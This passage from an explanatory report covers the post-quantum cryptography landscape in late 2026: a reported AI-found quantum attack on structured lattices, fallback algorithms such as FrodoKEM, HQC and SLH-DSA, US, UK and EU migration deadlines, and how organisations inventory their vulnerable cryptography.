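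Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because someone who rushes to change keys or settings is more likely to make a dangerous mistake than to prevent an attack. Ryan expected that working out what the result means for the standards would take weeks or months. NIST reached its own view sooner, saying on December 3 that it was still confident in the standards.

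Aaronson was much gloomier. Just before the paper came out, he wrote that structured lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He took little comfort in the impractical resources required, since researchers very often reduce such requirements. He also recalled asking in 2022, when NIST made its choices, why anyone would "dance on the ledge" by using structured lattices to save space, and never getting a fully satisfying answer.

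The paper turned out to be weaker than Aaronson had assumed. In an update that Tsai reproduces, he called the dependence on rank the most important new information, and wrote that the effect on encryption might strongly depend on whether anyone can improve that dependence. This considerably weakens his first verdict. The argument about the ledge still holds, because somebody has now found a way to use the structure, and until November the best defence of structured lattices was that nobody could.

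So the disagreement is mostly about how far the attack can improve. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will make the standards any easier to break. For the attack's complexity to exceed 2^1000 at n = 256, the multiplier in the exponent has to be above 15. It would have to fall to 2 to bring the complexity down to 2^128.

Ordinary engineering won't threaten ML-KEM. A twentyfold saving, like the one in qubits for breaking 2,048-bit RSA, would only reduce 2^1000 to about 2^996. A threat would need a new idea that greatly reduces the exponent. Mathematicians do find such ideas, and in 2026 AI models have produced them at a remarkable rate. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) is roughly right that there is no immediate threat but that the result shouldn't be dismissed.

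Kobeissi's description of the result as "very significant" is compatible with Vaikuntanathan's joke about the Earth, because Kobeissi was referring to what the algorithm reveals about lattices and Vaikuntanathan to whether anyone could run it. A bank choosing a replacement algorithm for this year can go by whether the result is usable in practice, but a satellite maker choosing one for 2045 also has to consider what it reveals about lattices.

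### The slightly subexponential classical attacks

Researchers have also used October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture about logic puzzles, to attack structured lattices as well as elliptic curves. These attacks need no quantum computer. In a footnote, CIRG calls them "slightly subexponential" and says they are separate from Anthropic's result.

The refutation is useful here because anyone can rewrite the search for a secret key as a logic puzzle. Whether a faster puzzle-solver then helps an attacker depends on how much the puzzle grows in the rewriting. Structure may help the attacker, because the shift rule lets a computer check a guessed key with far fewer operations than a fully random table requires, which makes the puzzle smaller.

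*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) shows how slight such a gain can be. Its attack, published in September before the refutation, applies to some forms of unstructured learning with errors. It takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, where n is the number of unknowns, up to an unknown constant factor in the exponent. ln ln n is about 1.9 for 768 unknowns and 2.6 for a million. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but the difference is so small that the unknown constant matters far more than the division by ln ln n at any size people use. The attack also needs as much memory as time, and it does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

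Nobody has estimated how much computation the newer attacks would need against ML-KEM's actual parameters. The review group said that the best attacks known before Anthropic's are far from practical, and it did not indicate that the newer attacks are an exception. The newer attacks still deserve attention because an improved version could run on existing computers.

Hu's paper also shows that theorists are making progress against unstructured lattices as well as structured ones. Only the quantum result distinguishes between the two.

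### Larger parameters

The easiest response is to use a larger version of the same algorithm. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 increases the public key from 800 bytes to 1,568 and the ciphertext from 768 bytes to 1,568, which would barely affect a website. The NSA already requires the largest versions for National Security Systems.

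Raising k works very well against the current attack because it multiplies the exponent. It would help less if someone removed the attack's dependence on rank, since four blocks might then take little more work to break than two.

Signatures are a harder case. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, against 2,420 for ML-DSA-44, and a web connection usually carries several signatures.

### Hybrids

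A hybrid offers good protection against a sudden break like that of SIKE, an algorithm that used elliptic curves in an unusual way. NIST was still considering SIKE in 2022 when researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had paired it with ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography would still have been protected, at least until quantum computers could break the elliptic-curve part. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) cites SIKE as an example of how quickly people can lose confidence in a new security assumption.

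The most widely used hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, protects against a classical break of ML-KEM in the same way. It also protects against a classical break of the curve, which many people suspected after December 2. It does not protect against a better quantum attack on ML-KEM, because a quantum computer large enough to run that attack could almost certainly run Shor's algorithm on the curve too.

Protecting against that case requires combining two post-quantum algorithms from different branches of mathematics. The review group encourages hybrids of this kind. They use more bandwidth, and each extra algorithm adds code that may contain mistakes.

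### Algorithms without the lattice structure

FrodoKEM is the best-known scheme based on unstructured lattices. Its table of coefficients is fully random, so Anthropic's algorithm has no pattern to exploit. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security already recommends it. The price is size:

| Algorithm | Job | Rests on | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
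| ML-KEM-512 | Key establishment | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | Key establishment | Unstructured lattices | About 9,600 | About 9,700 |
| HQC-128 | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes, structured | About 2,200 | About 4,400 |
| Classic McEliece, smallest version | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | About 261,000 | About 100 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signature | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
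| FN-DSA-512 | Signature | Structured lattices | 897 | 666 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

A practical answer to Aaronson's question about 2022 is FrodoKEM's size, though he didn't find that convincing. FrodoKEM would add about 19,000 bytes to each handshake, and a browser opens a new connection for almost every site it visits. The extra data is negligible for a video call or a large download, but sending it could use most of the battery in a cheap sensor that transmits a few bytes an hour over a slow radio link. An embassy sending cables that must stay secret for 50 years should find it easy to choose FrodoKEM, and could run it alongside ML-KEM.

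A halfway option is to keep some structure but change the pattern. Inquisitr reports that a relatively simple change to closely related lattice methods could protect against the attack. This would stop the algorithm Anthropic published, but it would be a less reassuring defence against later attacks, which might exploit the new pattern.

Code-based schemes hide a message by adding errors that only the key's owner can remove. NIST has picked one, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) explains that NIST passed over McEliece partly because it takes longer to generate keys. McEliece's very large public keys also make it a poor fit for web browsing, although they are less of a problem for two offices that exchange keys once a year.

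HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) uses codes instead of lattices, but it still has a regular structure. "Quasi-cyclic" means that it builds its tables by shifting rows, as ML-KEM does and for the same reason. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's method works on codes, but HQC is less reassuring than McEliece or FrodoKEM to someone whose main worry is that attackers will learn to exploit regular patterns.

For signatures, the fallback is SLH-DSA, whose hash functions have no algebraic pattern of this sort. Its signatures run from 7,856 bytes in the smallest version to 29,792 in one of the largest, and they are slow to generate. A manufacturer that signs a firmware update twice a year can easily accept that, and firmware keys are the most likely to stay in use longer than anyone predicts. A busy web server that signs thousands of connections a second would struggle. SLH-DSA also can't establish keys,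 so it doesn't help protect recorded traffic.

None of these is a reason to stay with RSA or elliptic curves. CIRG advises organisations to continue the migration, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the old systems than to run Anthropic's attack on the new ones. It also wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more algorithms with diverse designs, even if some are less efficient. Until they do, a company that stops trusting structured lattices can switch to a good standard for signatures but has much less choice for key establishment.

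## NIST guidance and the federal deadlines

The December call for faster migration did not change any legal deadline. US civilian agencies still have until the end of 2030 to protect key establishment on their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to replace the signatures on them, and until 2035 to finish the rest. Those dates could soon move earlier, because NIST has begun revising its own timetable for withdrawing RSA and elliptic curves. Most private organisations have no legal deadline.

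### Who sets which rules

NIST writes the cryptographic standards for civilian government. Federal agencies must use them, according to NIST, and companies and foreign governments often adopt them voluntarily. NIST's remit does not cover national security information. For National Security Systems, the NSA chooses the algorithms, and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems makes the choice binding. On June 12, 2026, President Trump gave that committee the power to issue binding directives to every agency that runs such a system, according to the guide *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*.

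The president sets the main deadlines for civilian agencies to finish migrating by executive order, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, works out the details. Congress passed a law in December 2022 requiring OMB to direct this work, so a later president could cancel Trump's deadlines but not the duty to plan a migration.

For example, NIST sets the algorithms for the tax authority's website, and the White House sets the deadlines. For a classified Navy network, the NSA and the committee set both.

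### What NIST recommended on December 3

In its statement, NIST called for two actions, "with both urgency and care". Organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. NIST and the world's cryptographers should also reassess how long the old algorithms will remain adequate, because AI is providing ever better tools for analysing them.

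The statement contains no new date and names no algorithm. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards as a group and called the older standards "quantum-vulnerable", a label that covers RSA and every elliptic curve. Engineers deciding whether they could use P-384 for another year, or whether to use a hybrid, had to consult the NSA's advisory from the day before.

According to Soghoian, who criticised NIST for leaving out so much, the agency is assessing whether its quantum-vulnerable standards are still adequate and will soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring them. NIST had published the current timetable 37 days earlier, after almost two years of work on the draft.

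Something must have changed in those 37 days. Anthropic's lattice papers can't explain the revision, because they concern the new algorithms and would be a reason to keep the old ones longer. NIST may be reacting to the undisclosed findings, or it may just be aligning its dates with the NSA's more urgent tone. Either way, organisations that planned around the October timetable should expect it to get shorter.

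### Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035

The October timetable comes from Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. It has two stages, which EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes:

- **After 2030, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves.** Federal systems may still use them, but the agency accepts the risk.
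- **After 2035, NIST will disallow them.** Federal systems may no longer use them.

The five years in between are for older technology and lower-risk systems. In *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), the NIST mathematician Dustin Moody says an organisation can plan better if it knows whether an algorithm will be forbidden after a certain date or "allowed but at the user's own risk".

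NIST's final guidance is stricter than its initial 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), which treated algorithms differently according to their security level. The draft's signature table, which the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB) reproduced, would have deprecated RSA and elliptic curves with 112 bits of security after 2030. Those with 128 bits or more, including P-256, P-384 and Ed25519, would have kept full approval until 2035. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

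P-256 therefore lost five years of full approval in October, five weeks before the public warning, and so did P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. Key length was never a good reason for a later date, because a large quantum computer would break a longer key almost as easily as a shorter one. This is a simpler explanation for the change than the AI findings, although the companies had been talking to the government since the summer.

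Outsiders could learn more from the next version. They would learn little if NIST moved both dates forward for everything, but it might instead give 256-bit curves an earlier date of their own. NIST rates both P-256 and 3,072-bit RSA at 128 bits of security, so treating them differently would suggest that it no longer believed that figure for the curve, which would come close to officially confirming Valsorda's theory.

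NIST can usefully shorten the timetable only so far. It estimates that adopting the new algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. If that period began when the standards came out in August 2024, adoption would finish between 2034 and 2044, so only the fastest case would meet even the current final deadline.

### The standards NIST has not finished

NIST has no finished standard for key establishment that avoids structured lattices. It chose HQC, a code-based algorithm, as the backup for ML-KEM in March 2025, but the standard was still unfinished in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

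ML-KEM took 25 months from selection to finished standard. At the same pace, HQC would be ready around April 2027. An approved laboratory must also test the products agencies buy, and NIST's validation programme must certify them. This takes about 18 months or more, so agencies might not have certified HQC products until late 2028. That rough projection would leave them only two years before the 2030 deadline for key establishment.

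FN-DSA, also known as Falcon, would give agencies a third post-quantum signature standard, with much shorter signatures than ML-DSA. Like ML-DSA, it uses structured lattices, so it wouldn't be a safe backup if attacks on those lattices improved.

NIST is running a separate competition for additional signature schemes and published its report on the second round in May 2026, according to its list of publications. Claude attacked one candidate, HAWK, in July. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical method. Nobody had to replace anything, because HAWK was only a candidate. This is a good argument for letting a competition take years, although the delay is risky when the algorithm under review is the only backup.

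A smaller project may help sooner. In April NIST published a draft of extra versions of SLH-DSA whose signatures are shorter because each key signs only a limited number of messages. These versions would suit a manufacturer that signs a few firmware updates a year.

### Executive Order 14412

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order Trump signed on June 22, requires agencies to move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by December 31, 2030, and to post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031. High-value assets are information or systems that the government has formally designated as especially important. High-impact systems are those whose failure to keep data secret, accurate or available would have severe consequences. National Security Systems are exempt because they have their own rules.

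The order does not require all systems to complete the transition by 2030, and it does not mention 2035. In press coverage, Otto writes that Trump moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin write that the order gave agencies until 2035 to finish.

The 2035 date is in a memo that OMB's director issued two days later. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, divided the work into five phases:

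1. In 2026 and 2027, agencies make inventories and plans.
2. In 2027 and 2028, they run pilots and move some priority systems early.
3. From 2028 to 2030, they move key establishment on all priority systems.
4. In 2031, they move signatures on the same systems.
5. By 2035, they finish everything else, depending on the risk and on what products they can buy.

Otto's version has some basis, because Vought also told agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. President Biden had set the same goal in 2022, with a 2035 deadline. But agencies could meet that goal and still have systems left to migrate, and the 2035 phase would make no sense if everything had to be ready by 2030.

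Vought's list of priority systems adds to Trump's any system with highly sensitive data and any that an agency considers especially vulnerable to a quantum computer. Agencies should also include systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, because of the threat of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. If a system can run neither PQC nor a hybrid, its owner must prioritize replacing it or shutting it down.

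Agencies had to submit their migration plans by October 22 and align them with NIST's timetable, but NIST didn't publish the final version until October 27. Earlier in October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had reported that none of 24 major agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it checked. The auditors found gaps in expertise, inventories, funding and test plans, EconoTimes reports.

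Certification may be an even tighter constraint. If it takes 18 months, a supplier has to submit its product by mid-2029 for an agency to have it by the end of 2030, and the agency still has to install it. Trump ordered NIST to speed up certification, with changes due by December 19, 2026.

### CNSA 2.0 and the rules for National Security Systems

On October 1, two months before its warning, the NSA (2026) announced measures to protect National Security Systems from quantum computers. Its deadlines came from existing committee policy. From 2027, all new commercial systems of this kind must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that can't. The NSA also promoted online resources for the people making these changes.

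The NSA's wording, "able to support", is weaker than Otto's statement that the January 1 rule requires new purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms. Under the NSA's wording, the Army could buy a radio in February 2027 and run it with P-384 at first, if the radio can switch to ML-KEM-1024.

The NSA sets later dates for exclusive use, when a system must refuse the old algorithms. Under CNSA 2.0, that date is 2030 for networking equipment and for signing software and firmware. It is 2033 for web and cloud services, operating systems, large certificate systems and small or specialised devices. Exclusive use matters for security because an attacker may be able to force a server to use P-384 if the server still accepts it.

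CNSA 2.0 also gives operators less choice than NIST does. It doesn't include SLH-DSA. The only hash-based schemes it allows are two older ones, LMS and XMSS, and only for signing firmware. All other signatures and all key establishment must use structured lattices. If someone greatly improved Anthropic's attack, a civilian agency could switch its signatures to SLH-DSA the same month, while the owner of a classified network would have to wait for the NSA to change its list.

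The Department of War set its own deadlines in its June 23 strategy. All of the department's systems must support PQC by the end of 2030 or be phased out, and must use it by the end of 2031, except for categories that have until 2033 under CNSA 2.0. A system with post-quantum encryption but old signatures doesn't count as finished.

| Date | Systems it applies to | Requirement | Source of the rule |
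|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New commercial National Security Systems | Able to support quantum-resistant algorithms | Committee policy and CNSA 2.0 |
| January 2, 2030 | Civilian federal systems | Support TLS 1.3 | Executive Order 14306 |
| 2030 | Older National Security Systems | Phase-out if they can't support the new algorithms | Committee policy |
| 2030 | Networking equipment and software signing in National Security Systems | New algorithms only | CNSA 2.0 |
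| End of 2030 | Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum key establishment | Executive Order 14412 |
| End of 2030 | All Department of War systems | Support PQC or face phase-out | Department strategy |
| End of 2030 | Certain federal contractors | Meet NIST's post-quantum standards | Planned rule, not yet in force |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves in civilian federal systems | Use only at the agency's own risk | NIST timetable, under revision |
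| End of 2031 | Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum signatures | Executive Order 14412 |
| End of 2031 | Department of War systems, with exceptions | Use PQC | Department strategy |
| 2033 | Web, cloud, operating systems and other remaining categories in National Security Systems | New algorithms only | CNSA 2.0 |
| 2035 | Remaining civilian federal systems | Complete the migration | OMB memo |
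| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves in civilian federal systems | No further use | NIST timetable, under revision |

### Britain and the European Union

Other governments have chosen similar dates. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set milestones for organisations to find their vulnerable cryptography and make a plan by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031, and finish by 2035. It kept those dates after the December warning.

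EU member states agreed a roadmap in June 2025 under which every country should start migrating by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and move as many remaining systems as feasible by 2035. Australia has a stricter deadline, asking organisations to stop using the old algorithms by the end of 2030. Coker puts the milestones for critical government systems in Canada, Australia and Japan between 2028 and 2030.

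The American, EU and British deadlines differ mainly in who has to comply. The American dates bind federal agencies but not power companies or hospitals. The EU roadmap covers critical infrastructure, which should migrate by the end of 2030 at the latest, but it is a recommendation that governments still have to turn into law. Britain's dates are also guidance.

EU rules that took effect in January 2025 require banks and insurers to have a policy for changing their cryptography when code-breaking advances, but set no deadline. A European bank could therefore have to respond to the December findings before a US bank does, though supervisors would find it hard to say what the right response is while the affected algorithms remain secret.

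### Whether the December call changed any legal duty

In the December documents, the agencies only urge people to move faster, although the US government can issue orders about cybersecurity. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and the Committee on National Security Systems can do the same for the systems it covers. The companies' phrase "as soon as possible" has even less legal force than the agencies' urging, since the companies have no authority over anyone else's systems.

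An earlier rule shows how the government turns this kind of phrase into a duty by adding a deadline. Agencies must support TLS 1.3 "as soon as practicable", but no later than January 2, 2030. Without that date, an agency that took until 2034 could argue that it had not been practicable to finish sooner.

The call could still indirectly lead to new duties. Vought told agencies to align their plans with NIST's timetable or a "successor document", so once NIST publishes stricter dates, agencies will have to plan around them even without a new order from the president. The committee could also turn the NSA's advice into a directive.

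Even the binding deadlines in Trump's order depend on Congress providing the money, and the order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce them. If the IRS misses the 2030 deadline, taxpayers can't sue it under the order. Pressure to comply would have to come from OMB, auditors and Congress.

### Private organisations without a deadline

None of the US deadlines applies directly to hospitals, banks, electricity companies, online shops or cryptocurrency exchanges. Trump ordered federal agencies to help critical infrastructure operators write migration plans, but he didn't require the operators to carry them out. The order doesn't cover state and local governments either.

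Companies that sell to the federal government are the main exception. Trump gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules until December 19, 2026, to propose a rule requiring certain contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The council then has to finalise the rule, and its definition of a covered contractor will determine which companies the rule applies to. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* predicts that large contractors will pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so a company that makes network chips might have to comply without ever dealing with an agency. This seems likely, since contractors will need compliant parts to meet the standards themselves.

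General data protection laws may also matter. American health insurers, for example, must take reasonable steps to protect patients' records but can choose their own algorithms. If an insurer lost records in 2032 because it was still using P-256, the public warning in 2026 would make it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps. No court has ruled on this yet.

For many private organisations, the first firm date is Chrome's March 2027 deadline for certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key. Google can enforce that deadline without any law.

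## Why organisations struggle to find their vulnerable cryptography

An organisation that wants to meet any of these dates must first find out what to replace. The NSA, the White House and most other advisers therefore start with a cryptographic inventory, a record of which algorithms, keys and certificates an organisation uses, and where. Few organisations have a complete one. They rarely buy cryptography separately. It comes built into web servers, door locks and payroll services, and works for years without anyone having to think about it. O’Shei (2026), in *Post-quantum migration breaks on network plumbing*, says the code that handles key exchanges is among the hardest things to find in a company's systems.

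### From a hospital's website to its infusion pumps

Imagine a hospital that starts its inventory at the public website and works inwards:

1. **The website.** Anyone can test which key exchanges it accepts and which algorithm signed its certificate. The hospital records both, along with the expiry date and the certificate authority. If a company such as Cloudflare handles visitors' connections, a second connection runs from that company to the hospital's own server, with settings that no visitor can see.
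2. **The patient records.** The hospital bought this system from a supplier, who built it around someone else's cryptographic library. The entry needs the version, the supplier's upgrade plans and the number of years the records must stay secret.
3. **Links to laboratories and insurers.** Both ends have to change, so the hospital needs a named contact at each partner.
4. **Payroll.** A cloud provider runs it and chooses the encryption. The hospital can record only what the contract promises.
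5. **A forgotten script.** Every night a small program sends billing files to an insurer. The employee who wrote it left in 2014, and the RSA key is pasted into the code. This entry needs an owner before it needs anything else.
6. **The internal certificate authority.** It issues certificates for laptops, Wi-Fi and medical equipment. The hospital must list everything that trusts its root, because anything it misses may stop connecting when the root changes.
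7. **The infusion pumps.** These use public-key cryptography both to talk to a server and to check their own firmware.

### Devices with a fixed signature check

A software update can fix the pump's connection to the server, but not a firmware check that begins with a root of trust built into the chip. The built-in code checks the next program's signature, that program checks the one after it, and so on. The manufacturer could move the later checks to ML-DSA, but this wouldn't help much, because someone who can forge the first signature can replace the second program with one that checks nothing.

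For each model, the hospital should record the exact algorithm and key size of the first check, whether anyone can change that check, how many pumps there are and when the manufacturer's support ends. It should also record how updates arrive. A pump that accepts them only through a cable is less urgent than one that accepts them over Wi-Fi, because a forger has to walk up to it.

Pumps of the same model often share a public key, so one broken key could let an attacker sign firmware for all of them. If breaking a key costs millions of dollars, firmware keys will be among the few worth breaking. The hospital can't remove the weakness itself, but it can isolate the pumps on their own network, switch off remote updates or buy new ones.

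Old hardware can sometimes support post-quantum encryption, though. The General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for the US government, has begun running it on employees' identity cards, according to CyberScoop's *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* (2026). That is encouraging because a smart card has very little memory. But agencies replace cards every few years anyway, so the result may not extend to equipment that stays in use longer, such as a scanner that a hospital may keep for 15 years.

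### One company's register

The most detailed public example comes from Zelenovic, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability*, who describe an anonymous European company that handles post, payments and digital identity. The company estimated how long each system's data must stay secret and how long the system would take to migrate. If the two together exceeded eight years, its assumed time until a quantum attack, it counted the system as exposed. Seven of the twelve published entries show the range:

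| System | Secrecy needed (years) | Migration (years) | Total | Cryptography recorded | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 5 | 2 | 7 | P-256 | High |
| Payroll service | 7 | 1 | 8 | Supplier's choice | Low |
| Links to partners | 8 | 3 | 11 | Elliptic curves | Medium |
| Payment gateway | 10 | 4 | 14 | Elliptic curves and RSA | High |
| Devices in sorting centres | 10 | 6 | 16 | RSA built into devices | Low |
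| Mainframe for settling payments | 10 | 7 | 17 | RSA and custom code | Low |
| Internal certificate system | 15 | 6 | 21 | RSA | High |

The company marked nine of the twelve as exposed. It called the links to partners "borderline", although 11 is well over 8, so someone seems to have relied on judgement instead of the sum.

The mainframe and the devices are among the slowest systems to migrate, and the company knows least about them. The company's scoring method sensibly gives a system higher priority when evidence about it is weak, so the mainframe got the highest possible score. The next step was to find it an owner.

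The December findings undermine this method because the company used one threat date for everything. A single date is reasonable if the danger is a quantum computer that breaks both RSA and elliptic curves, but P-256 needs an earlier date if it has a weakness of its own. Cutting the horizon from eight years to six for that curve alone would move the website from safe to exposed. The company would also need to check which curve is used in each entry marked only "elliptic curves".

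A register of its cryptography also helps a company respond to news, because it can use the register to reprioritise its systems in an afternoon.

Zelenovic and colleagues studied a single company in a regulated industry and found that responsibility for encryption was split among software teams, infrastructure staff, cloud services and suppliers, with nobody responsible for all of it. A small firm with no mainframe would have an easier time, but reliance on suppliers and the lack of an overall owner are problems almost everywhere.

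### What each discovery method misses

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scanning | Algorithms that a server accepts | Devices that are switched off or behind firewalls, and firmware checks |
| Traffic monitoring | Algorithms in real connections | Rare connections, such as a yearly backup |
| Source-code analysis | Calls to cryptographic libraries, and keys pasted into code | Products whose code the organisation doesn't have |
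| Binary analysis | Traces of algorithms in compiled programs | Encrypted firmware, and often whether the code ever runs |
| Certificate logs | Public web certificates issued for the organisation's names | Internal certificates and all key exchange |
| Supplier declarations | Closed products and cloud services | Anything the supplier doesn't know or won't admit |
| Cryptographic bill of materials | A product's algorithms, listed by component | Whatever the scan or declaration behind it missed |

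Browsers require certificate authorities to record public certificates in logs that anyone can search. A hospital can search these logs cheaply to find a website that some department set up and forgot.

Binary analysis can detect some cryptography by searching a compiled program for known constants. A program that uses P-256, for example, normally contains the curve's prime and base point. RSA is harder to spot because each key has its own modulus. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) cites a complaint that the common inventory methods never examine the compiled program. The complaint comes from a company that sells binary analysis, but it is fair, since customers often have only the compiled program.

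*quantum-safe* (2026) audited seven cryptographic libraries and found that none could list which of their algorithms a program uses. The paper presents a rival library that has an inventory feature.

O'Shei sees little value in asking suppliers whether they are "post-quantum ready", because the answer reveals little about what their software does when it runs. A supplier can truthfully say yes if its product supports ML-KEM, even if every customer still has it switched off. It is better to ask which algorithm the installed version uses for each job, and then test the answer.

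These methods work best together. Zelenovic and colleagues recommend checking code to see what a system is meant to do and traffic to see what it actually does. In the June memo that set the federal phases, Vought told agencies to add the results of code and network scans to a central bill of materials, because manual searches are often inadequate at this scale. Network scans can make old equipment fail by sending it unexpected traffic. The European company scanned in stages, starting with its most valuable systems.

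A scan can find an RSA key at a network address, but it doesn't show who is responsible for replacing it. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) therefore adds the owner, timing and dependencies to each technical finding. Kerner (2026), in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*, also stresses accountable owners, because discovery tools can miss critical dependencies.

### Whether AI speeds up the search

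Automation helps find cryptography in code. *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a scanner that checked 57,610 files from ten services in under six minutes and found 370 cryptographic components, 52 of which needed post-quantum replacements. The scanner found everything on the researchers' handmade list, but they admit that the list was incomplete, so it is unknown what both missed. The researchers could scan this code because they ran all ten services themselves, but a hospital can't scan its suppliers' code in the same way.

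There is less evidence for AI in particular. *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing* (2026) combines a language model with a simple search for 15 kinds of vulnerable cryptography. The search gives each match a confidence of only 0.5, since the word "ECDSA" might be in a comment or in code that never runs. A language model can read the surrounding code and judge whether the matched cryptography is actually used. Engineers still have to make and test the replacements.

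AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in code, so they can very likely find an old RSA call too. That should save the most time where an organisation has the code but nobody left who understands it, as with the hospital's billing script. It won't help with a pump whose manufacturer has gone out of business. A convincing test would be to hide known cryptography throughout a large company's systems, then compare how much of it engineers find with and without an AI model in the same number of hours.

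### Audits and surveys of readiness

The best evidence on readiness is still the Government Accountability Office's audit of 24 federal agencies, all of which fell short on inventories, funding or test plans. Only one agency had fully carried out even one of these three practices, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) is the public version of a restricted September 2025 report.

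Most of the inventories left out some high-impact systems or high-value assets, which agencies are supposed to migrate first. Some inventories lacked basic facts such as the operating system. Officials at one department said its unclassified systems supported more than 4 million physical and virtual devices. At one minute per device, checking them all by hand would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

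The auditors made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed and two partly agreed. The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, so it doesn't show what agencies have done since the June 2026 memo. The Office of the National Cyber Director told the auditors that it meant the inventories to grow more detailed each year, which is a reasonable defence of missing details but a weak defence for leaving out priority systems.

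More recent accounts are anecdotal but suggest the same problem. In May, FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that experts on a panel said many agencies couldn't confidently name the cryptography protecting their systems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*, Rosa Underwood, a cybersecurity adviser at the General Services Administration, said agencies ranged from unprepared to partly prepared.

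The figures on private companies come mostly from vendors. Axiad, a security vendor, reported in August that nearly half of enterprises had nobody leading their migration (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration*). It also found that companies were more confident than their testing and visibility justified. Axiad benefits from finding such gaps, so the exact share deserves some suspicion, but the lack of leaders is plausible because it matches what Zelenovic and colleagues saw inside a company.

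### What the migration may cost

The main official estimate of the cost of moving the US government's priority civilian systems to post-quantum cryptography is $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. It comes from the White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) and excludes National Security Systems. MeriTalk quotes the report's warning of a "high, but expected, level of uncertainty". According to The Stack, most of the money would be spent replacing systems that can't support the new algorithms.

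The estimated cost averages about $650 million a year over 11 years, a little under 1% of what civilian agencies spend on information technology. This is probably too low, because agencies based their estimates on inventories that the auditors later found incomplete, and a shorter timetable would mean replacing equipment before it wears out.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, forecast a higher share for businesses, about 2% of enterprise technology spending over the next two years, as reported in EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Predicts Quantum-Safe Upgrades Could Take 2% of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026). IBM sells this kind of work, so Krishna has a reason to forecast high spending. Still, the two figures are close enough to suggest that money isn't the main obstacle for large organisations. Small hospitals with fixed-signature devices could face a much bigger bill relative to their budgets.

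### How long earlier migrations took

SHA-1, a hash function that certificates and software signatures relied on, is the closest precedent, because mathematicians weakened it long before anyone could exploit the weakness:

| Year | What happened to SHA-1 |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers find a theoretical attack that takes 2^69 steps instead of 2^80 |
| 2006 | NIST tells agencies to stop using it for new signatures by the end of 2010 |
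| 2011 | NIST extends that deadline to the end of 2013 |
| January 2017 | Chrome stops accepting public website certificates signed with it |
| February 2017 | Researchers produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash |
| 2022 | NIST sets the end of 2030 for removing it from federal use altogether |

The public web took 12 years to move off SHA-1, and finished only a few weeks before a practical attack appeared. Federal systems will have taken 25 years if they meet their final deadline. SHA-1 was also easier to replace than quantum-vulnerable cryptography, because its successor already existed in 2005 and produced hashes only 12 bytes longer.

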